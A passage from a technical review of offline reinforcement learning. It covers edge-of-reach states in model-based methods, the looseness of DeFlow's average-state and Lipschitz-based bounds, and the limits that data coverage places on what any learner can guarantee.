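Perfect dynamics ruined performance on five of these seven datasets. On the other two, both halfcheetah, the score hardly changed, but the paper prints identical means and standard deviations for them, so one entry may be a copying error.

The theorem assumes that the program maximises the return over full-length runs, but most of these methods simulate only a few steps from a recorded state and use Q to estimate the return after that. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can be reached at the last step of such a run but not at any earlier step, whatever the policy does. They appear in the training data only as next states, so the program uses their values in targets but never trains those values. Unrecorded actions cause the same problem, but here every action in the state is untried.

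Values can explode even when all rewards are zero. If the network's extrapolated value for an edge-of-reach state stays 5 per cent above that of the state before it, and the discount factor is 0.99, each update multiplies the earlier state's value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Any initial error grows 48-fold after 100 updates and more than 200 million-fold after 500.

Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a task where a point moves around a plane and its next position is its current position plus its action. Simulated runs lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for places it had not observed, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The researchers eliminated the failure by inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up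 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

RAVL has no penalty on model error. It trains several Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate in the target. The estimates differ most at states where none of the networks has been trained, so taking the minimum lowers those values most. With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

The paper's larger claim is that earlier penalties worked mainly because they happened to discourage edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data. The strongest support comes from walker2d medium-expert, where Q-values without a penalty grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million per step could have justified them. The learned model's predicted rewards stayed below 10, so with γ = 0.99 their discounted sum could not exceed 1,000, and errors in those predictions therefore don't explain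 the explosion. Earlier methods' penalties also correlate positively with the disagreement between RAVL's Q-networks.

Replacing the model removes both the model error and the penalty, though, so the main experiment can't show how much each effect matters when the model is learned. Sims and colleagues accept that model error is a separate problem and that D4RL's dynamics are unusually easy to learn. They expect both problems on harder tasks and suggest combining RAVL with a penalty on model error.

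Longer simulated runs, like those in NEUBAY, are another way to address the edge-of-reach problem. They discount the error in the final Q and, if the model stays accurate for that long, leave fewer states out of reach. Liu and colleagues cite the problem as an example of a hidden bottleneck, and it may affect their own test. At low penalty weights, their policies left the square, although neither the reward nor the simple dynamics favored leaving.

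### Averages and large constants

DeFlow limits only the average correction, so corrections can still be large in a few recorded states, which could be the ones where the robot is closest to falling. Mu and Zhang call the resulting bound "an average-state statement, not a per-state guarantee".

The average also weights states by how often they appear in the log. If the new policy visits some states up to 20 times as often as they appear in the log, the earlier limit of 0.005 on the average W2² rises to 0.1 when the average is taken over the states that the policy visits. The bound does not limit the distance in states outside the log. DeFlow also only estimates the average from small batches, and Mu and Zhang point out that such an estimate does not certify the true average.

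A hard limit on the length of each correction would give a guarantee in every state. With a limit of 0.07, the policy would stay within 0.07 of the flow model everywhere, although the flow model itself extrapolates in unrecorded states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* limits its corrections in this way, and BRAC+ describes that paper's approach as too pessimistic in most cases.

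The limit could instead vary between states. Mu and Zhang measure how much the recorded actions vary among each state's five nearest neighbours, then average over the dataset to get a rough guide to a single limit for each task. Keeping the separate values would allow larger corrections where the recorded actions vary widely and smaller ones where they are similar. But Q may still be inaccurate where the actions vary widely.

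Large constants cause a different problem, because the bound still holds but is too loose to be of much use. The earlier bound from *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* multiplies a training loss by e^(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the flow's velocity field. Guaranteeing a typical distance of 0.1 would require a loss below 0.00018 for L = 2, where the factor is about 55, and below 0.000025 for L = 3, where it is about 403.

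The paper argues that standard networks always satisfy its smoothness assumption, but this again makes L finite, not small. Suppose the log contains torques of −1 and 1 equally often and the flow model fits them perfectly. Midway between the two torques, the slope of the velocity field at time t is

( t/(1 − t)² − 1 ) / (1 − t).

The slope is 2 at t = 0.5, 23 at t = 0.7 and 95 at t = 0.8. With L = 23, the factor e^(2L) is already about 10²⁰. The slope has to be steep because noise just below zero must end at −1 and noise just above zero at 1. A trained network will smooth the split somewhat, but the more accurately it separates the two torques, the larger the constant becomes.

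The bound is loose partly because the proof uses the absolute value of the slope, even where a negative slope brings paths together. If the log contains a single torque b in some state, the ideal velocity field is (b − x)/(1 − t), and its slope at t = 0.9 is −10. The theorem then allows a factor of at least e²⁰, or about 500 million, even though every path converges on b. Counting only slopes that push paths apart would reduce the factor to 1 in this case, but it would help much less with the two torques, where nearby paths do separate.

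### Behaviour that the data do not cover

Suppose a state has two possible actions, and the log records only one of them there, which leads to a return of 50. The other action leads to a return of 100 in world A and 0 in world B. The two worlds produce identical logs, so any algorithm, with any penalty, must choose the unrecorded action with the same probability p in both. Compared with the best policy, its expected loss is 50(1 − p) in world A and 50p in world B. At least one of these losses is 25 or more, however large the log is.

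A pessimistic learner sets p to 0. It loses nothing in world B and 50 in world A, so it never does worse than the recorded action but cannot discover the better one. A single gap in the data can remove the guarantee for the best policy. If the only short route to a goal passes through a doorway that no recorded run crossed, the guarantee fails even if the recorded runs cover the rest of the route perfectly.

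When the log does contain the necessary actions, statistical theory says how much data a learner needs. For a problem with S states, the variance-based penalty that Chen and colleagues analyse needs about

S C / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

transitions to come within ε of the best return, apart from constants and logarithms. C is the largest ratio between the best policy's share of time at a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. With a thousand states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives a billion transitions if C = 1 and ten billion if C = 10. If the best policy needs a pair that the data lack, C is infinite and no amount of data from the same source is enough. When networks approximate the values, even good coverage may not suffice, as the 1996 example of divergence with infinite data shows.

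A few expert runs may also be too little data. BRAC+ describes a log of mostly poor behaviour with a handful of expert runs that pass through otherwise unvisited states. A policy trained to stay near the recorded actions imitates the expert in those states, makes small mistakes and drifts into states with no data. The paper argues for ignoring the expert runs and combining the best parts of the poor ones. An action penalty can't produce that result because it doesn't account for how common the states are.

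Mu and Zhang write that a local correction cannot reliably recover distant behaviour that the data lack. They also tested the effect of new data by letting the policies collect experience after offline training and continuing to train them with the same limit on the correction. DeFlow's success on a 4×4 button puzzle rose from 4 to 100 per cent, and its score for opening a door with a robot hand rose from 0 to 99. Better coverage explains only part of these gains, since new experience also corrects wrong values and the policies trained for longer.

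Without new data, the only way past the two-worlds argument is to rule out one of the worlds in advance. If the next position is known to be a linear function of position and action, as in the problem Sims and colleagues used, a few varied transitions determine the dynamics everywhere. Knowing that Q is smooth also helps, but less. If its Lipschitz constant is 10, an action 0.05 away from a recorded one can differ from it in value by at most 0.5.

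A dynamics network's extrapolations implicitly depend on assumptions of this kind, which may be wrong. MOPO's model apparently generalised well enough for the halfcheetah robot to learn to jump, but not for the four-legged robot to learn to run at 60 degrees to the direction it ran in the recorded data.
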